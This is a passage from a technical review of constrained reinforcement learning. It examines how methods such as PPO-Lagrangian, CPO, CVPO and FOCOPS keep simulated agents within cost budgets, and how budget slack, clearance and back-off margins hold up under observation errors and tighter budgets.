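P3O, which is supposed to be more conservative than PPO-Lagrangian, finished with higher average costs in both groups. PCPO finished slightly higher than CPO. The navigation results don't support the idea that projection leaves more slack. If anything, CPO, PCPO and CUP ended further over the limit than the Lagrangian methods. But these results are noisy, with standard deviations that often exceed the means, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

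P3O's results vary between studies. During training in CRAX, it violated the limit more than PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS on all but one of the easiest tasks. The settings may be responsible, because Tomilin and colleagues start its penalty coefficient at 0.01 and multiply it by 1.1 when the policy exceeds the limit. The coefficient takes about 65 increases to reach 5, and until then the policy may gain more reward from exceeding the limit than it loses to the penalty. Starting with a large coefficient would avoid this delay.

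In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian keeps cost within the limit on 96 per cent of tasks, the highest share of any method, compared with 79 per cent for the PID version. These figures exaggerate the difference, because all five of the PID version's failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and PPO-Lagrangian's only failure had a cost of 25.3. When methods aim for the limit itself, passing or failing can depend on a fraction of a unit, and the choice of training runs can shift the cost by more than that. With the same settings on the easiest Point Push task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 17.6 over ten runs and 25.2 over the three runs of a separate test.

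The largest disagreement is between two sets of results from the same software, OmniSafe. Belouadah and colleagues report far higher costs for PPO-Lagrangian than OmniSafe's own results in three of the speed tasks: 24.3 compared with 12.1 for the ant, 25.5 compared with 5.9 for the humanoid, and 24.6 compared with 3.4 for the HalfCheetah running robot.

Different settings could contribute, but how the two measured cost may matter more. Belouadah and colleagues averaged cost over training, when agents take partly random actions to explore, whereas OmniSafe evaluated the policies after training. If OmniSafe switched off the randomness, a policy that had used its budget on accidental speeding would then have slack. It would also have some clearance, because it had learned to leave room for its own randomness. The trained cars in Car-Run may have gained their clearance the same way.

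### Aiming for clearance

Across these benchmarks, neither Lagrangian nor projection-based training leaves a systematic margin below the budget when the budget binds. Both control the agent's distance from hazards even less directly, because their update rules respond to total cost, not to that distance.

Total cost is a poor guide to how a policy behaves. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests on Point Push, limiting PPO-Lagrangian to smaller policy changes per update raised reward from 25.3 to 81.2 but barely changed cost, which went from 24.6 to 24.9. The two sets of policies have nearly the same slack but must behave very differently, and these figures don't show which of them passes closer to the hazards.

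Cost shaping, an addition to CPO that Achiam and colleagues used in most of their experiments, comes closest to aiming for a margin. They trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the cost of each step. An agent near a hazard therefore incurs cost before it enters an unsafe state, and the budget limits the sum of real and predicted costs.

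With independent, normally distributed errors in its speed, the simple car needed a clearance of 1.96σ to meet its budget of 5. We estimate that adding the predicted chance of speeding in the next ten steps to the car's cost raises the required clearance to about 2.8σ. The real cost falls to about 0.5, so the car gains slack as well as clearance.

The benefit depends on that randomness. If a car can hold its speed exactly at the limit, an accurate model predicts no chance of speeding, so shaping adds nothing to its cost and the car still has no margin below the limit.

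Achiam and colleagues introduced shaping to compensate for errors in CPO's own estimates, and it did so almost completely. They judged it by the resulting costs and did not measure how much farther the robots stayed from the boundary.

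## Which training methods hold up better when observations are wrong?

None of the standard training methods tested so far reliably keeps a policy within its budget under chosen errors. Liu and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with three other methods in Car-Run and Car-Circle, using an error size of 0.05. All four exceeded the budget of 5 by a wide margin in both tasks. FOCOPS and CVPO did far better than PPO-Lagrangian in Car-Run, but CVPO lost that advantage in Car-Circle.

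SAC-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. CVPO (constrained variational policy optimization) first computes action probabilities that would earn more reward within the budget, then trains the network to match them.

### Car-Run

The table lists the agents by their reward when observations have no errors. The four SAC agents differ in their entropy setting, which controls the size of the bonus for random actions.

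| Agent | Reward, no error | Reward, error chosen to raise cost | Cost, same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 625 | 184 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.1 | 545 | 600 | 168 |
| CVPO | 530 | 538 | 23 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.01 | 521 | 549 | 73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.001 | 516 | 550 | 90 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 540 | 27 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.0001 | 435 | 446 | 42 |

Clearance might explain these differences. An agent in Car-Run gives up reward mainly by driving more slowly, so a lower reward without errors should mean more room below the speed limit. Budget slack cannot explain the differences, because every agent had a cost below 0.5 without errors.

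Much of the table fits this idea. The two agents with the highest rewards had by far the highest costs, and FOCOPS earned 9 per cent less reward than PPO-Lagrangian but had 85 per cent less cost. CVPO is an exception, because it earned slightly more reward than the two middle SAC agents but had a third of one agent's cost and a quarter of the other's. The slowest SAC agent is another exception, with a higher cost than CVPO or FOCOPS, but its reward had a standard deviation of 137, so the average may combine very slow policies with fast ones.

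CVPO may have done so well because its cars sped up less in response to the errors. The errors raised its reward by only 1 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and 6 per cent for FOCOPS. The CVPO cars could therefore have had less clearance than the FOCOPS cars and still incurred no more cost.

Reward is only a rough measure of speed, though. Even with errors, the CVPO cars earned less reward than the PPO-Lagrangian cars did without errors, when the PPO-Lagrangian cars had almost no cost. The CVPO cars' average speed was therefore probably below the limit. Their 23 units of cost may have come from short bursts of speed, a few fast policies, or leaving the corridor.

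### Car-Circle

The ordering is much less clear in Car-Circle, where it also depends on the type of error.

| Agent | Reward, no error | Cost, error chosen to raise cost | Cost, error chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 447 | 39 | 89 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.001 | 437 | 66 | 54 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.01 | 437 | 93 | 35 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.1 | 414 | 113 | 44 |
| CVPO | 412 | 98 | 52 |
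| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.0001 | 370 | 84 | 53 |
| FOCOPS | 304 | 31 | 49 |

PPO-Lagrangian had the second-lowest cost under one kind of error and the highest under the other. The higher cost in each row is the fairer figure to compare, because the true worst case is at least that bad. By this measure FOCOPS did best, with a cost of 49, but it also earned the least reward, 32 per cent less than PPO-Lagrangian. Among the other agents, giving up reward brought no visible benefit. CVPO and the most random SAC agent earned 7 to 8 per cent less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, and both had higher worst costs.

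The reward formula helps explain this. Apart from a small term specific to the robot, the reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1 + \big|\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - R\big|},$$

where $(x, y)$ is the car's position relative to the centre, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its velocities, and $R$ is the radius of the target circle. The numerator is the car's speed around the centre times its distance from the centre, and the denominator grows as the car leaves the circle. Cost depends only on whether $|x|$ exceeds a limit.

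In Car-Circle, a car that follows the same path at half the speed earns half the reward and passes just as close to the boundary. A car that turns earlier also loses reward, but it stays farther from the boundary. Because either change lowers the total reward, a low reward is weak evidence that the car stays farther away.

### More random actions did not help

SAC-Lagrangian makes it possible to test whether a larger bonus for randomness makes agents less sensitive to observation errors. A larger bonus might have helped because more random actions make a policy smoother in the sense of the earlier bounds.

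When errors were chosen to raise cost, the agents with the largest bonus had the highest cost of the four in both tasks. From the smallest bonus to the largest, the costs were 42, 90, 73 and 168 in Car-Run, and 84, 66, 93 and 113 in Car-Circle. Clearance may partly explain the Car-Run result, since the agents with the largest bonus also earned the most reward there. It doesn't explain the Car-Circle result, because there they earned less reward than the agents with the two middle bonuses.

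A policy can become smoother without becoming safer. Suppose an observation error shifts the average action by 0.1, and actions are normally distributed around that average. The total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the error is 0.38 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.04 if it is 1, even though the average action shifts by the same amount. If the action is a car's acceleration and the error persists, the random part largely averages out over many steps, while the shift keeps increasing the car's speed.

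### Weaknesses in the comparison

The first weakness is that the errors were not chosen equally well for each method. The search for harmful errors relies on learned estimates of future cost or reward, which SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO learn during training. PPO-Lagrangian does not need these estimates, so Liu and colleagues trained them separately for that method. They believe the strength of the errors depends heavily on the quality of the estimates.

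In an experiment with mixed errors in Car-Circle, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 39 when the search considered only cost, but 85 when the search gave reward a quarter of the weight. PPO-Lagrangian's apparent advantage in that column therefore came at least partly from a poor search.

The FOCOPS cars that Fan and colleagues tested in Car-Run incurred no cost at an error size of 0.10, while Liu and colleagues' cars incurred a cost of 27 at 0.05. A difference in clearance is not the obvious explanation, because both sets of cars gave up similar shares of reward relative to PPO-Lagrangian. It is more likely that Fan and colleagues used a weaker search for harmful errors, since the errors they chose also did little harm to PPO-Lagrangian at 0.05.

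Another problem is that results depend on tuning. Changing one setting of SAC-Lagrangian raised its Car-Run cost from 42 to 168, which spans most of the range between the methods. Versions of the same method can also differ widely, as the PPO-Lagrangian policies of Xu and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues did under random errors in Car-Circle.

Liu and colleagues tested random errors only on PPO-Lagrangian and its variants, so their results don't show how FOCOPS, CVPO or SAC-Lagrangian would perform under ordinary sensor noise. Their comparison also covers just two tasks, both with the same simple car, and omits CPO and PCPO.

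### Trust-region methods under noise

As of late 2026, there appear to be no published tests of CPO, PCPO or CUP with errors in the observed state. The closest evidence is GS and colleagues' comparison of PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO builds on TRPO, a trust-region method, but TRPO-Lagrangian controls cost through λ instead of a constraint on each update. Both agents had a training budget of 25 and the same settings for λ.

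In their test, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They added normally distributed noise to the observations, scaled to the range of each observed quantity, and ran 10,000 episodes at each noise level.

| Noise level | PPO-Lagrangian: cost over 100 | Task failed | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost over 100 | Task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 83.1% | 14.2% | 69.2% |
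| 0.10 | 20.4% | 87.8% | 14.2% | 80.1% |

TRPO-Lagrangian did somewhat better than PPO-Lagrangian at every noise level, but the share of very costly episodes rose about fivefold for both. At a noise level of 0.05, PPO trained without any constraint exceeded a cost of 100 in 14.6 per cent of episodes, less often than PPO-Lagrangian, so training with the constraint no longer gave any safety advantage.

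These violations differ from those in Car-Run, where the errors made the car drive faster and earn more reward. Here, noise of 0.05 reduced TRPO-Lagrangian's average reward from 23.4 to −0.8, so the car made no useful progress, while its average cost rose only from 28.9 to 37.0. The noise seems to have left the car wandering, sometimes into hazards, so the result is little evidence of how close the policy normally drives to them.

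GS and colleagues also trained only one policy per method. With 10,000 episodes, the sampling error in each policy's percentage is less than half a point, but another training run of the same method could give a different result. Without any noise, their PPO-Lagrangian policy for a simulated ant exceeded a cost of 100 in 80 per cent of episodes, while their TRPO-Lagrangian policy never did. PPO-Lagrangian kept the ant well within the same limit in OmniSafe's results, so the 80 per cent probably reflects one bad training run.

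*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) tested two other constrained methods, CRPO and PCRPO, on a simulated walking robot. It added noise to either the robot's actions or the cost signal the agent receives during training. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without it. These results don't settle how either method would respond to a faulty speedometer, because an observation error changes what a trained agent does, while a wrong cost signal changes what the agent learns.

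### A comparison that would decide the matter

A fair test would have to separate three things that existing tests mix together: how much clearance a policy keeps, how strongly it reacts to an error, and how well the tester chose that error. The simple car shows how to separate the first two. Suppose the car has clearance $m$, and a constant error of size ε raises its speed by $k\varepsilon$. The car starts to violate the limit when ε exceeds

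$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m}{k}.$$

A car with a clearance of 0.10 that begins to incur cost at an error of 0.05 must have a $k$ of 2, meaning it doubles the error. A second car with a clearance of 0.05 and a $k$ of 1 would have the same $\varepsilon^*$, and a test at a single error size could not distinguish the two.

The comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Train PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CVPO, CPO, PCPO and CUP on the same tasks, with many runs per method and several settings for each. If policies trained by the same method differ in their cost under error with a standard deviation of 20, then five policies per method give the difference between two methods a standard error of about 13. Twenty policies reduce it to about 6.
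2. Compare only policies with nearly equal reward and cost when observations are correct. Unmatched methods can be far apart. In a task called Point Goal, *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a reward of 2.8 and a cost of 42 for PPO-Lagrangian, but 7.2 and 110 for CUP.
3. Record clearance directly at every step, as speed below the limit or distance from the boundary. The average could hide a few close approaches, so the smallest clearances matter most.
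4. Increase ε gradually from zero, using random, constant and chosen errors, and note where cost begins to rise. Measure episode length too, so that early crashes don't pass for safety.
5. Choose harmful errors in the same way for every method. After training ends, fit new estimates of reward and cost to each finished policy, run several searches, and keep the most harmful result. If random errors do more harm than chosen ones, the search has failed.

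Matching would take the most compute, because it requires training many more policies than the final comparison uses. CPO and PCPO would add to this. *CAPSULE* (2026) notes that both rely on compute-intensive second-order calculations.

If policies with equal clearance then had equal costs under error, the training method would matter only through the clearance it leaves, and a designer could aim for that clearance with any method. If CVPO policies still had lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian policies with the same clearance, the difference would have to come from how the policies respond to errors. The Car-Run results are only weak evidence of such a difference because they come from five training runs per method on a single task.

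## Does fragility grow as the budget gets tighter?

A designer who distrusts an agent's sensors can keep the agent farther from the hazard by setting a smaller budget, but only if something random in training already pushes the agent over budget sometimes. Even then, a policy with a tight budget can look more or less fragile than one with a loose budget, depending on whether we measure the extra cost in units, the cost relative to the budget, or how often episodes go over budget.

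### When training includes random motion

Suppose wind and bumps change the simple car's speed at each step by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, independently of other steps. The wind is there during training, so the violations it causes count towards the budget. Assume also that the car holds one target speed throughout. (It could instead drive more slowly most of the time and speed on purpose for a few steps, which would change the figures.)

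As with the sensor errors earlier, a budget of 5 violations in 200 steps requires a clearance of 1.96σ. An allowed violation rate of α requires a clearance of $z_\alpha\sigma$, where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. A budget of 0.2, or one violation every five episodes, allows a rate of 0.1 per cent and requires 3.09σ. A tighter budget therefore does move this car further from the limit.

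Now give the trained car a speedometer with its own independent errors, of standard deviation 0.5σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the true speed varies around the target with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (0.5\sigma)^2} = 1.118\,\sigma.$$

The clearance has not changed, so the new violation rate is $\Phi(-z_\alpha/1.118)$. For a budget of 5, this rate is Φ(−1.753), or 4.0 per cent, and the cost rises to 8.0. The table repeats the calculation for four budgets. Its last column is calculated as if each step had an independent chance of a violation.

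| Budget | Clearance | Violation rate, without and with error | Extra cost | Cost as a multiple of budget | Episodes over budget, without and with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.28σ | 10%, 12.6% | 5.2 | 1.26 | 44%, 84% |
| 5 | 1.96σ | 2.5%, 4.0% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 38%, 81% |
| 2 | 2.33σ | 1%, 1.9% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 32%, 72% |
| 0.2 | 3.09σ | 0.1%, 0.29% | 0.37 | 2.9 | 18%, 44% |

As the budget tightens, the extra cost from the same speedometer error falls from 5.2 violations per episode to about one every three episodes. Relative to the budget, the harm grows from 1.26 times to 2.9 times. At every budget, the error roughly doubles the chance that an episode goes over, and that chance stays highest where the budget is loosest.

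The multiple grows because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. Widening the distribution by 12 per cent raises the share of steps beyond 1.28σ by about a quarter but nearly triples the share beyond 3.09σ. At an allowed rate of one in a million, the same speedometer would multiply violations by about 11. The multiple is the relevant measure for someone who has certified a rate of 0.1 per cent, though the extra cost matters more to someone who pays for each violation.

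A constant error gives the same pattern. If the speedometer always reads 0.5σ too low, the extra cost falls from 23 at a budget of 20 to 0.8 at a budget of 0.2, while the multiple rises from 2.2 to 4.8.

Whether the extra cost falls as the budget tightens depends on the distribution of the wind, though. Suppose the wind changes the speed by at most $a$ in either direction, with every change in that range equally likely, and the speedometer's errors are distributed the same way up to $a/2$. A budget of 20 then requires a clearance of 0.8$a$, and the speedometer adds 4.5 to the cost. A budget of 5 requires 0.95$a$, and the speedometer adds 10.1. A budget of zero requires $a$, and the speedometer adds 12.5. Here the tighter budget is worse by every measure, because a car on a tight budget has few or no violations for errors that slow it to cancel.

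If the randomness came from the agent's own exploration and a tester switches it off, the car keeps the clearance it learned. When the only remaining noise is normally distributed speedometer error of 0.5σ, the car trained on a budget of 20 has a cost of about 1, and the car trained on a budget of 5 has a cost of about 0.01. The speedometer errors would have to be as large as the original noise to bring either car back up to its budget. In this situation, a tighter budget helps by any measure.

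### When training includes no randomness

The original car faced no wind, so it could drive at exactly the limit on every step except its 5 fast ones. Cutting the budget from 5 to zero removes only those fast steps, so the car gains no clearance below the limit.

Random speedometer errors again turn half of the steps at the limit into violations, which adds a cost of 90 for a budget of 20, 97.5 for a budget of 5 and 100 for a budget of zero. Tightening the budget makes this car slightly more fragile in added cost but much more fragile relative to the budget, because the total cost rises from 5.5 times a budget of 20 to 20.5 times a budget of 5. For a budget of zero the ratio is undefined, and practically every episode goes over budget.

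A budget of zero also rules out slack, because costs are never negative and so the average cost cannot fall below the budget. Clearance is then the only possible margin. A policy meets this budget only if it incurs no cost in any episode, apart from events with probability zero.

A cost limit of zero causes problems in training. The convergence analysis for CSPO, a Lagrangian method from Belouadah and colleagues, assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. *SB-TRPO*, which proposes a method for zero-cost constraints, points out that the Lagrange multiplier λ can then never fall, because the cost can't go below the limit. If λ starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if λ climbs too high, the agent stays permanently too cautious.

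A rising λ probably pushes an agent that explores at random away from the hazard, because every accidental violation raises λ again. But for the car with no randomness, λ stops rising as soon as the car settles at the limit, where its cost is already zero.

### Fewer violations to learn from

So far the agent has known exactly where cost begins. A real agent has to learn this from experience, and a tighter budget gives it fewer violations to learn from. In a batch of 20,000 steps, a policy that violates the limit on 2.5 per cent of steps produces about 500 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it produces about 20, and the uncertainty rises to 22 per cent.

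As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of which states are dangerous gets worse, which in turn makes the policy less safe. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox and contrasts it with sparse rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, where success produces more of the data the agent needs.

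Their analysis concerns a function that scores how soon a policy will violate the constraint:

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to the first violation. With γ at 0.97, the value they use for costs, a violation 10 steps away gives a score of 0.74 and one 100 steps away gives 0.05. If the policy never violates the constraint from $s$, the score is 0 and they call the state feasible.

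Suppose we estimate $F$ by averaging $K$ independent runs from the same state. Let $N$ have mean $\mu_N$ and standard deviation $\sigma_N$, both finite. The first theorem bounds the expected relative error of the estimate $\hat F$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F - F}{F}\right| \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}}.$$

The bound rises with both the average and the spread of the time to a violation. Here, a policy is safer if each step is less likely to bring the agent closer to a violation. A safer policy takes longer on average to reach one, and the second theorem shows that the spread does not shrink.

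A random walk makes this easier to see. An agent starts 10 steps to the left of a hazard and moves right with probability $p$, otherwise left. It has to advance by one position ten times, and each advance takes an independent random time, so the variances add:

$$\mu_N = \frac{10}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma_N^2 = 10\cdot\frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^3}.$$

Yang and colleagues multiply by the square of the distance instead, which exaggerates the spread but leaves its direction unchanged. When $p$ is 0.9, the agent takes 12.5 steps on average to reach the hazard, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Lowering $p$ to 0.6 raises the average to 50 steps and the standard deviation to 35.

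The theorems are narrower than the name "paradox" suggests. The second one covers only states that are far from a violation and from which both policies will eventually violate the constraint. It also requires each policy to be at least as likely to approach the hazard as not to, so it doesn't apply to a policy that has learned to stay away altogether.

The first theorem is about a bound on the error, and the actual error can be far smaller. For example, an agent might have a constant chance of a violation at each step. When that chance falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, the bound for an average of 100 runs rises from 71 per cent to about 19,000 per cent, while the typical error rises from 4 per cent to 11 per cent. The bound's second term doesn't depend on the number of runs, $K$, so it stays above zero even with infinitely many runs, when the average would be exact.

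Relative error can also overstate the practical harm. Yang and colleagues' experiments treat a state as feasible if its estimated score is at most 0.1, which corresponds to a violation that is certain to occur in about 76 steps. Mistaking a score of 0.01 for 0.02 is a 100 per cent error, but the agent would act the same way, because errors matter only near the threshold.

A car that misjudges the limit could be more fragile. If its estimate is slightly too high, its true clearance is smaller by the same amount, even before any sensor error. Underestimating the limit would add clearance, but reward draws the agent towards states whose danger it underestimates, so the two kinds of error are unlikely to cancel out.

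### Collecting violations on purpose

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to violate the constraint while staying close to the main one. When the running share of feasible states exceeds 95 per cent, the second policy collects half of the samples, and the total number of samples stays the same. The algorithm reweights the second policy's samples according to how likely the main policy would have been to produce them. Training takes place in simulation, so the extra violations harm nobody.

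The tests of FDPI covered 14 simulated tasks, with a cost limit of zero and five training runs per task. Violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored samples in nearly all tasks without the second policy, and the share was about ten times higher in most tasks when it was added. With the second policy, errors in the learned danger scores also clustered more tightly around zero in the four tasks where they were measured.

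The effect on safety was clearest in Point Goal, where the average cost fell from 0.61 to 0.09 and reward fell by about 3 per cent. In Point Push, the cost fell from 0.78 to 0.44, a drop well within the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, both versions had zero cost, so no reduction was possible.

More violations did not always help. When the threshold was 50 per cent instead of 95, the second policy took over more often, and average cost across eight tasks rose from 0.3 to 2 per cent of an unconstrained agent's cost. Nearly all of the increase came from one task, Car Push. Yang and colleagues suspect the samples had become too different from the main policy's.

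These experiments support the idea that data about violations improves the scores, but they are weaker evidence for the full cycle, in which becoming safer eventually makes a policy less safe. This is because the second policy changes more than the number of violations, and each version's errors come from states that its own policies visited. Every run had the same limit of zero, so the experiments do not show whether the estimates get worse as the budget shrinks.

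*SB-TRPO* reports a related result for its own algorithm, which normally works without critics, the learned estimates of future reward and cost. Adding critics raised the average cost from 15 to 36 in Point Button, from 16 to 38 in Car Goal and from 18 to 25 in Point Goal. The paper's explanation is that the reward critic learns from frequent signals and the cost critic from rare ones, which biases training towards risk. But reward also rose by a factor of two to five, so the higher cost may only reflect more capable and more active agents. Removing the critics from CPO had no clear effect.

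### Experiments with different budgets

Several studies have trained the same method under different budgets, all with correct observations:

- Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost adapted to the limit in all of their environments, at some price in reward.
- *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* trained CUP on a simulated swimmer with limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and reports that it learned safe policies stably at each.
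- Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO in Point Goal under several limits and found that it kept recovering quickly from violations as the limit tightened.

These results show that training can make cost follow the budget, but not how close the agents came to the hazard. Without wind, the car's cost also matches its budget exactly as the budget falls from 20 to zero, but the car stays no farther from the hazard.

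In harder tasks, cost stops following the budget when the budget is zero. *SB-TRPO* compares 12 methods on eight tasks with a budget of zero, and every method had violations in all six navigation tasks. The table gives results for Point Goal, in a version with more hazards than the one used to test FDPI. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of episodes with a violation.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes with any violation | Average cost of those episodes |
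|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 53% | 79 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 21% | 81 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 14% | 66 |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 19% | 95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 66% | 133 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 85% | 129 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 32% | 56 |

Most CPO episodes had no violation, but those that did had an average cost of 66. So these agents usually avoided the hazards, and when they failed, they failed for dozens of steps rather than going slightly over a strict limit. The agents with the fewest violations may well have kept a large clearance, but only by not doing the task. Their rewards were negative, which here means they made no progress towards the goal.

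The speed-limit tasks were easier. CPO had no cost with a hopping robot and almost none with a swimmer. These tasks are the most like the car's, because a policy can reach zero cost while running just below the limit. Testing them with a faulty speed reading would therefore be informative.

None of these studies varied the error in the agent's observations. The closest is an experiment by Tomilin and colleagues that replaced the agent's usual measurements with camera images. The agents earned less reward, and the constrained methods no longer stayed reliably within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. However, the agents used the same images in training and testing, so the experiment did not introduce observation errors after training. It also kept the limit at 25 throughout.

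### A policy that takes its budget as an input

Testing a range of budgets normally requires training a new policy for each one. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use only recorded data to train a single policy that receives its budget as part of the state. Their method first estimates $Q^*_C(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then picks the most rewarding action whose $Q^*_C(s,a)$ is within its current budget δ.

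After each step the budget has to be updated. Subtracting the cost just incurred works if nothing is random. When the environment is random, an unlucky transition can leave the agent in a state from which no action fits the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore set the next budget to

$$\delta' = V^*_C(s') + \frac{\delta - Q^*_C(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V^*_C(s')$ is the lowest expected cost achievable from the new state. In other words, the agent always gets enough budget for the safest way forward, plus whatever it had to spare before. They prove that the expected total cost then stays within the original limit.

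The proof assumes correct observations. If the car's speedometer reads low, the formula computes every quantity from the wrong state. It never subtracts the cost that actually occurred, so the car could break the limit at every step while the calculated spare budget stayed intact. A smaller starting budget would not fix this, because the agent would misjudge its costs in the same way.

The method was tested on 38 tasks with three cost limits each. In Car-Run, one of the tasks from the observation-error experiments, it used 98 per cent of its limit on average. The tables average over the three limits, so they do not show whether the method behaved differently under the tightest one.

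One of Brahmanage and Kumar's smaller experiments does vary both the budget and a source of error. An agent moves through a grid, and each move goes as intended only with probability $p$. They vary $p$ under two budgets and compare their method with the exact optimum. Both stay within budget whenever possible, but their method earns slightly less reward. When $p$ is too low, no policy can meet the budget.

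This is like the first of the two car examples, since the planner knows how unreliable the moves are and can leave room for them. It can't do this for an observation error that appears only after training. Liu and colleagues did add such errors, but they used a budget of 5 in every task, and GS and colleagues used 25. None of these experiments varies both the budget and the observation error, so the predictions for the two cars remain untested on trained agents.

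## What restores a margin, and what does it cost?

A designer who expects observation errors can prepare for them with budget slack, clearance or a smoother policy. All three usually reduce reward, by amounts that vary greatly with the remedy and the task.

### Training to a lower limit

The simplest remedy is to train the agent to a limit of κ − δ while the real budget stays at κ. If training works, this adds δ of slack. To find the price, let $R(\kappa)$ be the best reward return that any policy can earn with budget κ. The slope of this curve is the Lagrange multiplier λ, so for a small δ

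$$R(\kappa) - R(\kappa - \delta) \approx \lambda\delta.$$

A larger cut in the budget loses at least this much reward per unit of budget, because the curve of best reward against budget is concave. If a fair coin chooses between the best policies for budgets of 2 and 6 at the start of each episode, the mixture has an average cost of at most 4 and earns the average of their rewards. The best policy for a budget of 4 must earn at least that much. The same argument works for any two budgets, so the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and its slope can only stay the same or rise as the budget shrinks.

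With policies A and B from earlier, each unit cut from the budget lowers the reward by 5 until only A is left, with its cost of 2 and reward of 100. If there is also a third policy with no cost and a reward of 70, the agent has to mix it with A when the budget is below 2, and each further unit cut lowers the reward by 15.

For the car in the wind, λ rises much more steeply. Suppose the car's reward at each step equals its speed. One more unit of budget allows the violation rate to rise by 1/200, which reduces the required clearance by $\sigma/(200\,\varphi(z))$, where $z$ is the clearance in standard deviations and φ is the standard normal density. Over 200 steps, the car gains $\lambda = \sigma/\varphi(z)$. The last column of the table assumes that σ is 1 per cent of the speed limit.

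| Budget | Clearance | λ | Reward lost compared with driving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.96σ | 17σ | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.33σ | 38σ | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 3.09σ | 297σ | 3.1% |

The multiplier λ grows about fiftyfold between the first row and the last, but the whole budget cut reduces the reward by less than 2 per cent. λ is very high only over a narrow range of small budgets.

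In trained agents too, tightening the cost limit can reduce reward only slightly. *SB-TRPO* compares standard methods under cost limits of 15 and zero. In the speed-limit tasks and Car Circle, the looser limit made agents much less safe and added little reward. In harder tasks, it raised reward modestly.

Slack, however, can absorb at most δ of extra cost, and δ cannot exceed the budget. In Car-Run, random errors added 16.5 to the average cost, more than three times the budget of 5, so no amount of slack could have absorbed them. A lower limit would have helped there only by adding clearance, and it adds clearance only if something random in training already causes violations.

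### Moving the hazard boundary

Chemical engineers have long added a safety margin directly. The most profitable way to run a plant usually puts some temperature, pressure or purity exactly at its permitted limit, called an active constraint. Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues (1994) explain in *Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control* that disturbances can then easily cause a violation, so the operating point has to move into the permitted region. The size of that move is the "back-off", and they measure its cost by the change in the plant's economic objective.

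*Economic Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2017) gives a rule for choosing the back-off and illustrates it with a product that must be at least 95 per cent pure. The purity meter may be wrong by 1 percentage point, and imperfect control makes the purity vary by another 2. If the product goes straight to a customer, the plant should aim for 98 per cent. If it goes into a large mixing tank, 96 per cent is enough, because the variation averages out and only the meter's bias remains.

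A cost budget also limits an average, but slow steps do not offset fast ones the way purer batches offset impure ones in the tank. The car therefore cannot use the tank's smaller margin and needs one that covers both the bias and the variation in its speedometer.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to apply the cost before the car reaches the limit. If the car incurs a cost of 1 whenever its speed exceeds the limit minus $m$, its best plan is to drive $m$ below the limit. It gains this clearance even if training contains no randomness. In Car-Run, a clearance equal to the error size would reduce the car's speed by about 3 per cent, though a car that overreacts to errors would need a larger clearance. The method adds no slack, because the car can still use its budget on 5 steps of real speeding.

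The designer still has to choose $m$. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) notes that large back-offs guarantee that the constraints are met but hurt performance, while small ones allow better performance but may not satisfy the constraints with the required probability. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) uses a numerical search to find the smallest back-off that meets the required probability, and reaches probabilities as high as 99 per cent in its case studies.

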